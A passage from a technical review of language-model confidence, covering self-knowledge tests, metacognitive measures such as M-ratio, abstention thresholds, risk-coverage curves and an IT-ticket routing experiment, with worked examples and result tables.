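| Reward with Brier penalty, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was nearly the same, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with the ordinary one. Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from calibration. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored about 0.235, so better ranking accounts for only about 0.025 of the fall from 0.37 to 0.21.

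The ordinary model's token probabilities ranked its answers slightly better than the newly trained confidence did, but their ECE was 0.36, so they too ranked well while being badly calibrated. A strictly increasing correction would leave their AUROC at 0.72. The new reward's advantage is clearer on the other question sets, where the confidence trained with it had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.60 for the token probabilities. Its ECE there was still 0.21, so the change of subject hurt its calibration more than its ranking.

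A Brier penalty doesn't always improve ranking. In the experiment by Wang, Luo and colleagues described earlier, a similar reward lowered ECE without raising AUROC, because the model rarely stated low confidence to begin with. The missing paragraphs may have helped Damani and colleagues' model learn when to state low confidence, since they gave it a visible reason for doubt in many training questions.

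Later methods change where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) still subtracts the Brier penalty but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate calibrator alongside the model. After training on mathematics, the calibrator stayed well calibrated on factual questions and ranked answers competitively. It was also useful on models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, though it may transfer less well when training has changed a model's internal representations more.

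## Whether the ranking shows knowledge of the model's own limits

When a model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, it may have some information about what it knows. It may also just be recognizing hard questions. The skeptical argument has four steps:

1. A model's confidence predicts, better than chance, which of its answers are right.
2. Some questions are hard for almost every model, and others are easy for almost every model.
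3. An estimate of how hard a question is for models in general therefore also predicts, better than chance, which questions a particular model gets right.
4. So a good ranking could come entirely from judging general difficulty, without any information about the particular model.

The argument shows only that a high AUROC can't establish whether a model has information about itself, because a model could get one with or without such information.

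A better test compares two models. If a model's confidence contains information specific to that model, it should predict that model's errors better than another model's confidence does.

Suppose Model A is good at chemistry, Model B is good at law, and both answer the same 100 questions. The table gives their confidence in two cases. In the first, it depends only on how difficult each question is in general, and in the second it also depends on whether the question is in the model's own subject.

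| Questions | Model A | Model B | Both, judging difficulty only | A, with self-knowledge | B, with self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | right | right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 chemistry | right | wrong | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 law | wrong | right | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 40 hard | wrong | wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first case, either model's confidence ranks A's answers with an AUROC of 0.98, even though neither model can tell which subject A is good at. In the second case, the AUROC is 1.00 using A's confidence and 0.96 using B's. A's complete self-knowledge gives it an advantage of only 0.04 over B on the whole test, because the models get the same result on 80 of the 100 questions. On the other 20 questions, the AUROC is 1 using A's confidence and 0 using B's.

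A difference in ability can also distort the test. If B has more knowledge than A and can see A's answers, B can use that knowledge to find A's mistakes. This could hide a real advantage that A has in judging itself.

### Twenty models judging their own chances

Moran and Whiting ran a test of this kind on 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six sets of 421 to 1,000 questions each, covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before trying a question, the models had to say whether they could answer it, usually with a yes or no, so no model could judge an answer by reading it.

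For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions where one said yes and the other said no, and checked whether the one that said yes did better. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 for no relationship and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was only just above chance in both subjects, at 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics.

Even this small effect may not reflect self-knowledge. A model that refuses every question and always says it can't answer would look very good at judging its chances relative to a capable and confident model, even though it never distinguishes one question from another. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every set except MATH, a collection of competition problems.

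On MATH, the effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, which had a median correlation of 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models or two ordinary models showed no significant effect. The reasoning models often solved the problem to decide whether they could solve it. Their yes-or-no answers can still be useful, but Moran and Whiting don't count them as self-knowledge, because the model has to do the task to find out.

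The researchers also asked one or two models per question set for the same judgment 20 times, and used the share of yes replies as the model's confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models predicted the model's results better than its own confidence did, and the seventh was nearly a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.750 for the group's average and 0.622 for the model's own confidence. But averaging over many models cancels out their individual errors, so the group's average could predict better even if each model had some information of its own.

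A model's final yes or no also left out some useful information from its reasoning. A simple classifier that counted features of the question and of the reasoning text, such as the words "maybe" and "wait", predicted GPT-4o's results on a general knowledge exam with an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.632 for GPT-4o's own repeated judgments.

The study is good evidence against self-knowledge in yes-or-no predictions, but these are a coarse measure because a model that assigns 55% confidence to one question and 95% to another may output yes for both. The researchers also removed the source passages from the general knowledge questions, which probably left some questions that no model could answer and so increased the effect of difficulty shared across models.

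### Looking inside the models

A model may have information about itself that it doesn't report. To look for this information, researchers train one predictor on the model and another on a different model, then compare how well each predicts the first model's errors.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would get exam questions right, without showing them its answers. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's 78.2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Llama gets about 78% of the exam right, so always predicting success would score about the same.

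When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of the exam right.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on the combined past results of eight models. It predicted those models' results better than eight copies each trained on one model's results, with an average AUROC 0.041 higher. Other models' successes and failures therefore help predict a given model's results, which is consistent with the skeptical argument. The model could still contain additional information that those results don't provide.

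Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for that information on the questions where models disagree. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the activations of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, taken at the end of each question. One probe used a model's own activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, and others used a different model's activations to predict the same thing.

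Across all questions, a model's own activations generally had no clear advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations did about 5% better, with an advantage in all nine factual comparisons. In mathematics they still had no advantage.

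The comparison on disputed questions slightly favors a model's own probe. Model A usually succeeds when Model B does, so a probe trained to predict A's success from B's activations learns to use signs that B will succeed. On the disputed questions, those signs always lead to the wrong prediction for A, so part of the 5% may come from B's activations misleading the probe. But B's activations could mislead it in this way only if they contained information specific to B.

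The advantage on factual questions grew in the later layers of the network. This would fit a process in which each model retrieves facts from its own memory, with success depending on what that model learned. The result is the best evidence here that general difficulty doesn't explain everything, but the effect is small and concerns internal activations, not the confidence a model states.

Some evidence also suggests that models can predict their own behavior. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. According to Ashuach and colleagues' summary, each model predicted its own choices better than other models could predict them, though often only in simple settings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, asking how their behavior would change if a prompt were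 different. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own.

Predicting which answer a model will give is different from predicting whether that answer will be right. A model could predict perfectly that it will answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia and still have no information that "Sydney" is wrong.

### Consistency instead of correctness

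Yax and colleagues found this difference when they trained models to predict their own accuracy. As described earlier, on questions unlike the training material, the trained confidence followed how concentrated a model's answers were on one option. The researchers call this concentration output consistency. For a question with *K* options, to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, it is

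$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

The numerator is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88. The model answers correctly 97% of the time if the favored option is right and only 1% of the time if it is wrong, but its consistency is the same because the formula doesn't depend on which option is right. A confidence that follows consistency will therefore be high in both cases.

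In the medical test mentioned earlier, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was high on many questions of both kinds. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the model did worse than that on many questions.

For arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the test problems were very similar to those in the training set, even though the test was meant to cover a new category. When models trained on arithmetic judged science or medical questions, their confidence correlated more closely with consistency than with accuracy.

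Yax and colleagues interpret the two patterns as two kinds of self-assessment. Consistency is a property of the model's current state, so it is available for any question. A model has to learn its accuracy from a record of past results, much as an outside observer could learn that it is good at addition and bad at ophthalmology. Models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. When the researchers placed the probe halfway through the network, the link with consistency remained but most of the link with accuracy disappeared.

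This complicates the skeptical argument, because a ranking based on consistency uses the model's own state without showing whether its beliefs are true. But it doesn't refute the argument, since different models may be undecided about the same questions. The study also used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and the trained versions could predict accuracy but not answer questions.

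Repeated errors also appear when researchers compare whole answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more samples. All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second's eight. Agreement among samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, compared with 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence. In this test, stated confidence must have reflected something besides agreement among the samples, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the models made only 17 errors in total.

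### When the activations and the stated confidence differ

A model's stated confidence may rank its answers poorly even when its activations contain information that would improve the ranking. The forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues gives mixed evidence for this. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a probe of the activations and the stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well. For two general-purpose models, the probe ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did and was better calibrated.

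| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Some of the models' reasoning contained the answer or a probability before the end, which could have given the probe an unfair advantage. Without those responses, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the 95% interval for GLM-4.7-Flash just included zero. The probe's better ranking is therefore well supported only for GLM-4.5-Air.

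The Eternis model's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already ranked its forecasts with an AUROC of about 0.76. In a larger version of the model, confidence was almost the same whether or not the model reasoned first, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Most of the information behind the confidence was therefore available once the model had read the question and the accompanying news articles.

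The written reasoning was a less reliable guide. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time, which clearly changed the forecast in 460 cases. In 107 of them, the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

A probe trained on the model's activations might rank forecasts well by detecting whether the supplied articles contain a likely answer, rather than by detecting the model's own limits. The 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. Another model could also judge whether the same articles contain a likely answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the probe with one trained on another model's activations, as Ashuach and colleagues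 did.

### Comparing models of different ability

AUROC is also hard to compare between models that differ in ability. For example, a model that can barely tell positive reviews from negative ones has weak evidence for most of its decisions, and no confidence rating based on that evidence can rank its answers well. A model that tells them apart more easily has more evidence both for making its decisions and for rating them.

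Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, measures ability with a number called *d′* ("d-prime"). It assumes that each review produces a certain amount of evidence on a single scale. Evidence from negative reviews follows one normal distribution and evidence from positive reviews another, both with a standard deviation of 1. *d′* is the distance between their means, and one can calculate it from the model's answers:

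$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal distribution. If a model calls 84% of positive reviews and 16% of negative ones positive, *d′* is *z*(0.84) − *z*(0.16) = 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2.

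An ideal observer is one whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the decision, so that the confidence is higher the further the evidence lies from the dividing line. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and a dividing line halfway between the means, an ideal observer gets these results:

| *d′* | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

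All three observers make full use of their evidence, yet their AUROCs differ by up to 0.24 because of ability alone.

Meta-*d′* corrects for this. It is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the model actually gave. Researchers estimate it by finding the value that best explains how often each rating goes with right and wrong answers. They then divide it by the model's actual *d′* to get the M-ratio:

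$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Two models can rank their answers equally well, each with a confidence AUROC of 0.66, but differ in how much of their evidence they use. Suppose the first gets 69% of its answers right, so its *d′* is 1. If the rest of its ratings also fit the ideal pattern, its meta-*d′* and M-ratio are both 1. The second gets 84% right, so its *d′* is 2, but its meta-*d′* is still 1. Its M-ratio is therefore 0.5, which means it uses less of its evidence than the first does.

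*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to three models. The models judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, whether sentences came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" was missing from a sentence. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each result is based on 10,000 or 20,000 sentences.

| Task | Model | *d′* | Meta-*d′* | M-ratio | AUROC |
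|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Film reviews | Mistral Medium | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral Medium | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
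| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral Medium | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on film reviews to 0.57 on missing words, but its M-ratio hardly changed, which suggests that its ability to rate its own answers was about the same on both tasks. The missing-word task was much harder for it, so it had less evidence to rate its answers with.

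AUROC and M-ratio can differ on which result is better. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on film reviews than Mistral had on speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio. The two measures mostly agreed when Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task.

The standard method for computing the M-ratio assumes a choice between two alternatives and normally distributed evidence with equal spread. Researchers have recently questioned whether the ratio is fully independent of ability and of a general tendency toward high or low confidence.

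*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows what can go wrong when these conditions don't hold. An earlier version calculated M-ratios for four open models on trivia questions with free-text answers. These questions don't offer a choice between two alternatives from which to calculate *d′*, so Cacioli had to calculate both *d′* and meta-*d′* from the same table of confidence and correctness. This forces their ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli has since withdrawn those results.

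The July 2026 version instead measures how much knowing the model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. This measure works with any number of possible answers. With token probabilities as the confidence, the reduction ranged from 15% for Gemma 2 to 30% for the base version of Llama 3, and the four models ranked in the same order as they did by AUROC.

Cacioli also corrected a grading error. The original software often marked correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Under the old grades, less accurate models appeared to have more informative confidence. After the correction, this pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

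The skeptical argument also applies to the M-ratio, which corrects for differences in ability but not for difficulty that all models share. Some reviews are ambiguous to every reader, so they give every model weak evidence. A model that lowers its confidence on those reviews can have an M-ratio of 1 without having any information that other models lack.

### When the source of a ranking matters

Servajean and Servajean argue that managing risk requires only that confidence predict correctness, whatever process produces it. That is enough for many uses. In the example with chemistry and law, suppose Model A's confidence reflects only general difficulty, and it passes the 40 hardest questions to a person. Its accuracy on the remaining 60 is 83%, compared with 50% on all 100, even without any self-knowledge.

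The source of a model's confidence matters when a system uses confidence to choose between models. If both models' confidence reflects only general difficulty, they tie on every chemistry and law question, so the system has to choose at random and gets 50 questions right on average, the same as either model alone. If each model is more confident in the subject it knows better, the system can send chemistry to A and law to B and get 60 right.

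The source of a ranking also matters when a model is asked about a new subject. A ranking learned from past results may not carry over, because it depends on having seen similar questions. A ranking based on consistent answers carries over better, but it places repeated errors near the top, and catching them requires checking against something other than the model's own answers.

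## What a ranking is enough for and what needs accurate probabilities

A ranking is enough when someone has to pick a fixed number or share of a model's answers and every mistake would be equally bad. For example, an editor with time to check five of Model 1's ten answers can check the five with the lowest confidence, the answers to questions 6 to 10. Four of these are wrong, so the editor finds four of the five errors. Five answers picked at random would contain 2.5 errors on average. Model 1 gave all five of the answers the editor checks a confidence of 0.90 or more, but this doesn't matter because the editor uses only their order.

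Other uses depend on the numbers themselves.

| Use | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Checking the 50 least confident of 1,000 answers | a ranking |
| Sending the least confident 10% of questions to a stronger model | a ranking |
| Withholding the least confident 20% of answers | a ranking |
| Keeping errors below 5% of the answers given | a ranking and some answers marked right or wrong |
| Deciding whether one answer is worth giving when errors have a known cost | accurate probabilities, or a ranking and some marked answers |
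| Choosing what to check when some errors would cost more than others | accurate probabilities |
| Pricing a bet | accurate probabilities |
| Combining estimates from several sources | accurate probabilities |

The benefit of sending questions to a stronger model also depends on that model doing better on them. If low confidence only reflects general difficulty, the stronger model may fail on many of the same questions.

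### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and silence scores 0. (Here *c* is a cost, not a confidence.) An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), so it is worth giving when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0 \iff p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold for answering is 0.50 if a wrong answer loses 1 point, 0.75 if it loses 3 and 0.90 if it loses 9. If wrong answers lose nothing, as on most benchmarks, the threshold is 0 and guessing is always the better choice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a threshold *t* in a test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. This is the same rule in reverse, so a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 points.

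With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Model 1 answers all ten questions, because all its confidences are above 0.75. It gets five right and five wrong, and scores 5 − 15 = −10. Answering only its top four would have scored 4. Model 2 has a confidence of 0.50 in every answer, so it answers none and scores 0. It avoids a loss because its confidences are accurate, but a positive score would require a ranking like Model 1's.

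### Bets, unequal costs and combined estimates

The fair price, in dollars, of a bet that pays $1 if an event happens is the event's probability. Forecasts that the Eternis model gave a confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time. A trader who paid 93 cents for such a bet on each forecast would have lost an average of 23 cents per bet, however well the model ranked its forecasts.

Accurate probabilities also matter when errors have different costs. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of two answers. An error would cost $1,000 in the first and $400 in the second, and the model's confidences are 0.90 and 0.70. Based on those confidences, the expected losses are $100 and $120, so the reviewer should check the second answer. But if the true probabilities of being correct are 0.80 and 0.65, the ranking is the same while the expected losses are $200 and $140, so the reviewer should check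 the first.

Errors in the numbers can also reverse a conclusion that draws on two sources. Suppose one source gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2. If the sources are independent and the claim started at even odds, multiplying their odds gives 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. If the first source is overconfident and its 0.9 should be 0.7, the combined probability falls to 0.37, and the claim is more likely false than true.

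Choosing between models raises a similar problem, because each model's ranking of its own answers doesn't put the models' confidences on a common scale. A system that always used the more confident of Models 1 and 2 would use Model 1 every time, since Model 1's confidences are never below 0.90.

### Turning a ranking into a threshold

Model 1's stated confidence gives the wrong threshold for when to answer, but a set of marked answers can supply the right one. Suppose the ten questions are a trial set with known answers, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. Answering only the question the model is most confident about scores 1. Adding the others in order of confidence takes the total to 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, −1, −4, −7 and −10. The total is highest after four answers, so on new questions of the same kind the model should answer when its stated confidence is at least 0.96.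 That number is only a cut-off in the ranking and doesn't mean that 96% of the answers above it will be right.

Correcting the confidences first leads to the same choice, because after isotonic regression only the top four exceed the theoretical threshold of 0.75.

Ten marked answers are too few for a reliable threshold, though. Even if half of the answers above the threshold were wrong in the long run, four in a row would be right about 6% of the time. Choosing the threshold that did best on the trial set inflates the result further. To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of the answers above a threshold fixed in advance are wrong, one needs 59 marked answers above it with no errors.

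*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that uses marked answers to find the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping their error rate below a chosen limit. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes that a good ranking alone doesn't guarantee such a limit, because choosing a threshold from a limited sample carries a separate statistical risk.

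A threshold for withholding a fixed share of answers is easier to set, because it doesn't require marking answers as right or wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies systems that can stop a model partway through its reasoning. It sets thresholds on one half of a test set and applies them to the other half. The share of questions withheld differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average in every setting. Both halves came from the same test, so the result doesn't show how closely the thresholds would meet the target on a different mix of questions.

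*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) showed that a model's confidence scores can also be corrected without marked answers. They sampled two answers to each of many questions, recorded whether the two agreed, and used isotonic regression to predict agreement from the confidence of the first answer. Each pair gives only a yes or no, but the share of agreements among many pairs with similar confidence shows how often the model would repeat its answer. Once the regression is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

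The method improved calibration in tests of nine reasoning models. However, its mathematical guarantee covers agreement and not correctness.

### Risk-coverage curves

Each threshold gives one combination of answers given and errors made. To compare all the thresholds at once, researchers draw a risk-coverage curve. Coverage here means the share of questions answered, and risk means the share of those answers that are wrong. (Statisticians also use "coverage" for the share of intervals that contain the true value.)

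Model 1's risk is 0 up to 40% coverage. It is 20% at 50% coverage, 17% at 60%, and 50% when the model answers everything. Model 2's risk is 50% throughout.

The area under the curve, or AURC, summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. With *N* answers and no ties, it is the average

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

where *R*ᵢ is the error rate among the *i* most confident answers. Model 1's AURC is 0.20 and Model 2's is 0.50. This curve is the stepwise accuracy-rejection curve turned upside down, and the two areas add up to 1. Unlike AUROC, AURC depends directly on accuracy, so even a perfect ranking of five right and five wrong answers has an AURC of 0.18. This makes it suited to choosing between whole systems.

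An error at high confidence raises the AURC much more than one at low confidence. With ten answers, an error in the most confident answer counts toward all ten error rates and adds 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1⁄10 = 2.93 to their sum, while an error in the least confident answer counts only toward the error rate over all ten answers and adds 0.1.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, used these weights as a training reward. The model gains the weight for a right answer and loses it for a wrong one, so it earns the most reward by ranking its right answers highest. AURC penalizes only errors, and the researchers added the gain so that the model would also learn from right answers. They report a better trade-off between risk and coverage than training for accuracy alone or using Damani and colleagues' Brier penalty, including on tasks unlike the training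 material.

This reward depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not train a model to make the numbers accurate. One would still need answers marked right or wrong to find the confidence threshold that suits a particular penalty for wrong answers.

### How many right answers abstention loses

Even with a fairly good ranking, abstaining to avoid errors can mean withholding many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when writing biographies. Some of these models are now old, and factual questions may be harder to rank than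 other kinds, since Tao and colleagues found better uncertainty estimates on reasoning tasks than on tasks that depend on knowledge.

To measure how many right answers are lost when such a ranking is used to filter out errors, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew the confidences of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then used isotonic regression to make the calibration nearly perfect. With the resulting AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC was at least 0.95.

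The simulation counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. At the 5% target, the model answers about 41% of the questions (36% correctly and 5% incorrectly), so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. With the same two distributions, lowering that 12% to 10% would mean discarding about 75% of the right answers, and lowering it to 5% would mean discarding about 97%. The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions at the highest confidences, and real models could do better or worse.

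Yona and colleagues propose that models give uncertain answers with a suitable hedge instead of withholding them. This keeps the right answers available, but readers must decide whether to rely on each answer given the consequences of an error, so the hedge needs a reliable meaning. The researchers want it to match how consistently the model gives the same answer. On their scale, 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to this consistency and 1 means a perfect match. Current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Even a model with a perfect score wouldn't hedge an error that it makes every time.

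### An experiment with IT tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested the cost rule on a public set of 47,837 support tickets in eight categories. A system could route each ticket to a category automatically or leave it to a person. Correct routing had a cost of 0, leaving the ticket to a person had a cost of 1, and incorrect routing had a cost of 5. If *p* is the probability that the system's category is correct, automatic routing has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*), which is no more than the cost of using a person when *p* is at least 0.80.

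Gupta trained four conventional classifiers on 33,486 tickets, used another 4,784 to choose a threshold for each, and tested them on the remaining 9,567. The next table shows the test results for the simplest classifier, a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in each ticket.

| Confidence threshold | Tickets routed | Accuracy of routed tickets | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
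| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

Gupta used the marked tickets to choose a threshold of 0.60, which reduced the cost by 38.1% compared with routing everything. Applying the theoretical threshold of 0.80 to the uncorrected confidences would have reduced it by only 27.2%. The table shows the effect of the classifier's underconfidence. Tickets with a confidence between 0.60 and 0.70 must have been classified correctly about 85% of the time, which made them worth routing, unlike those between 0.50 and 0.60, which were classified correctly about 73% of the time.

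Gupta also tested four language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 of the tickets, each with and without examples in the prompt. The highest accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 87.9% for the best conventional classifier on the same tickets. After isotonic regression, the language models' confidences were well calibrated, with ECEs between 0.014 and 0.049, but their AUROCs changed by no more than 0.007. In seven of the eight tests, no ticket reached a corrected confidence of 0.80, so people would have handled them all. In the eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples routed 19 tickets, all correctly, which saved 1.9%.

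With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 and was right 45.9% of the time. Routing all the tickets with the model would have cost about 2.7 per ticket, compared with 1 for leaving them to people. The correction changed every confidence to 0.480. This still didn't rank the tickets, but it was enough to prevent the loss.

This experiment is weak evidence of how well language models could do the job, because they had only the category names and at most 24 examples to work from, and some categories, such as "Miscellaneous", are hard to interpret without a definition. The costs were also illustrative. When Gupta tried 16 combinations of costs with the logistic regression, choosing a policy on marked tickets beat both routing everything and routing nothing in 14 of them.

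### Leaving the decision to the model

A model could also decide for itself whether to answer by weighing its confidence against the penalty for being wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied this penalty and tested whether several leading models abstained more often as it rose. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was high enough to make frequent abstention the best strategy.

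*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a more flexible response from Gemma 3 27B. Without a stated threshold, Gemma tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%. When the researchers gave it a threshold, it abstained more often as the threshold rose or its confidence fell. But its confidence had too little effect on its decisions, since a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. Gemma's task may have been easier, because a model given only the penalty has to work out the threshold itself.

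Researchers can also train a model to abstain, which builds the decision into the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared this approach with selective answering, in which a separate threshold withholds the least confident answers. They point out that a comparison is fair only at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. If one model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right, the first makes fewer errors. But the second gives more right answers, and it might also be 99% right if it gave only its most confident 5%.

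At the same coverage, a method can lower risk by giving better answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Let *r*₀ be the original model's error rate and *k* the coverage. Zhang and colleagues show that

$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{k} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-k}{k}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

*G*ₐₙₛ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers given. *G*_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then withholds 30 answers, of which 24 are wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 23%. If training also corrects four of those errors, the risk falls to 17%, even though the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

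This comparison used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL, which rewards a right answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1, had lower risk than selective answering with the original model because it gave better answers. It was no better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. The original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL left unanswered, and on 84.6% of those left unanswered by selective answering with semantic entropy.

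Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only for accuracy and applied selective answering afterward. The table gives average risk at the coverage of each abstention method, with selective answering based on a probe's confidence.

| Abstention method | Risk of that method | Selective answering, original model | Selective answering after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
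| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The lead over TruthRL is small and comes from one model. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the new approach's average risk was 5.05 points lower on Qwen3-8B but 0.30 points higher on the other two models. Training for accuracy also made some confidence signals worse at ranking answers, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe was less affected because the researchers retrained it on each new model, which requires more marked answers.

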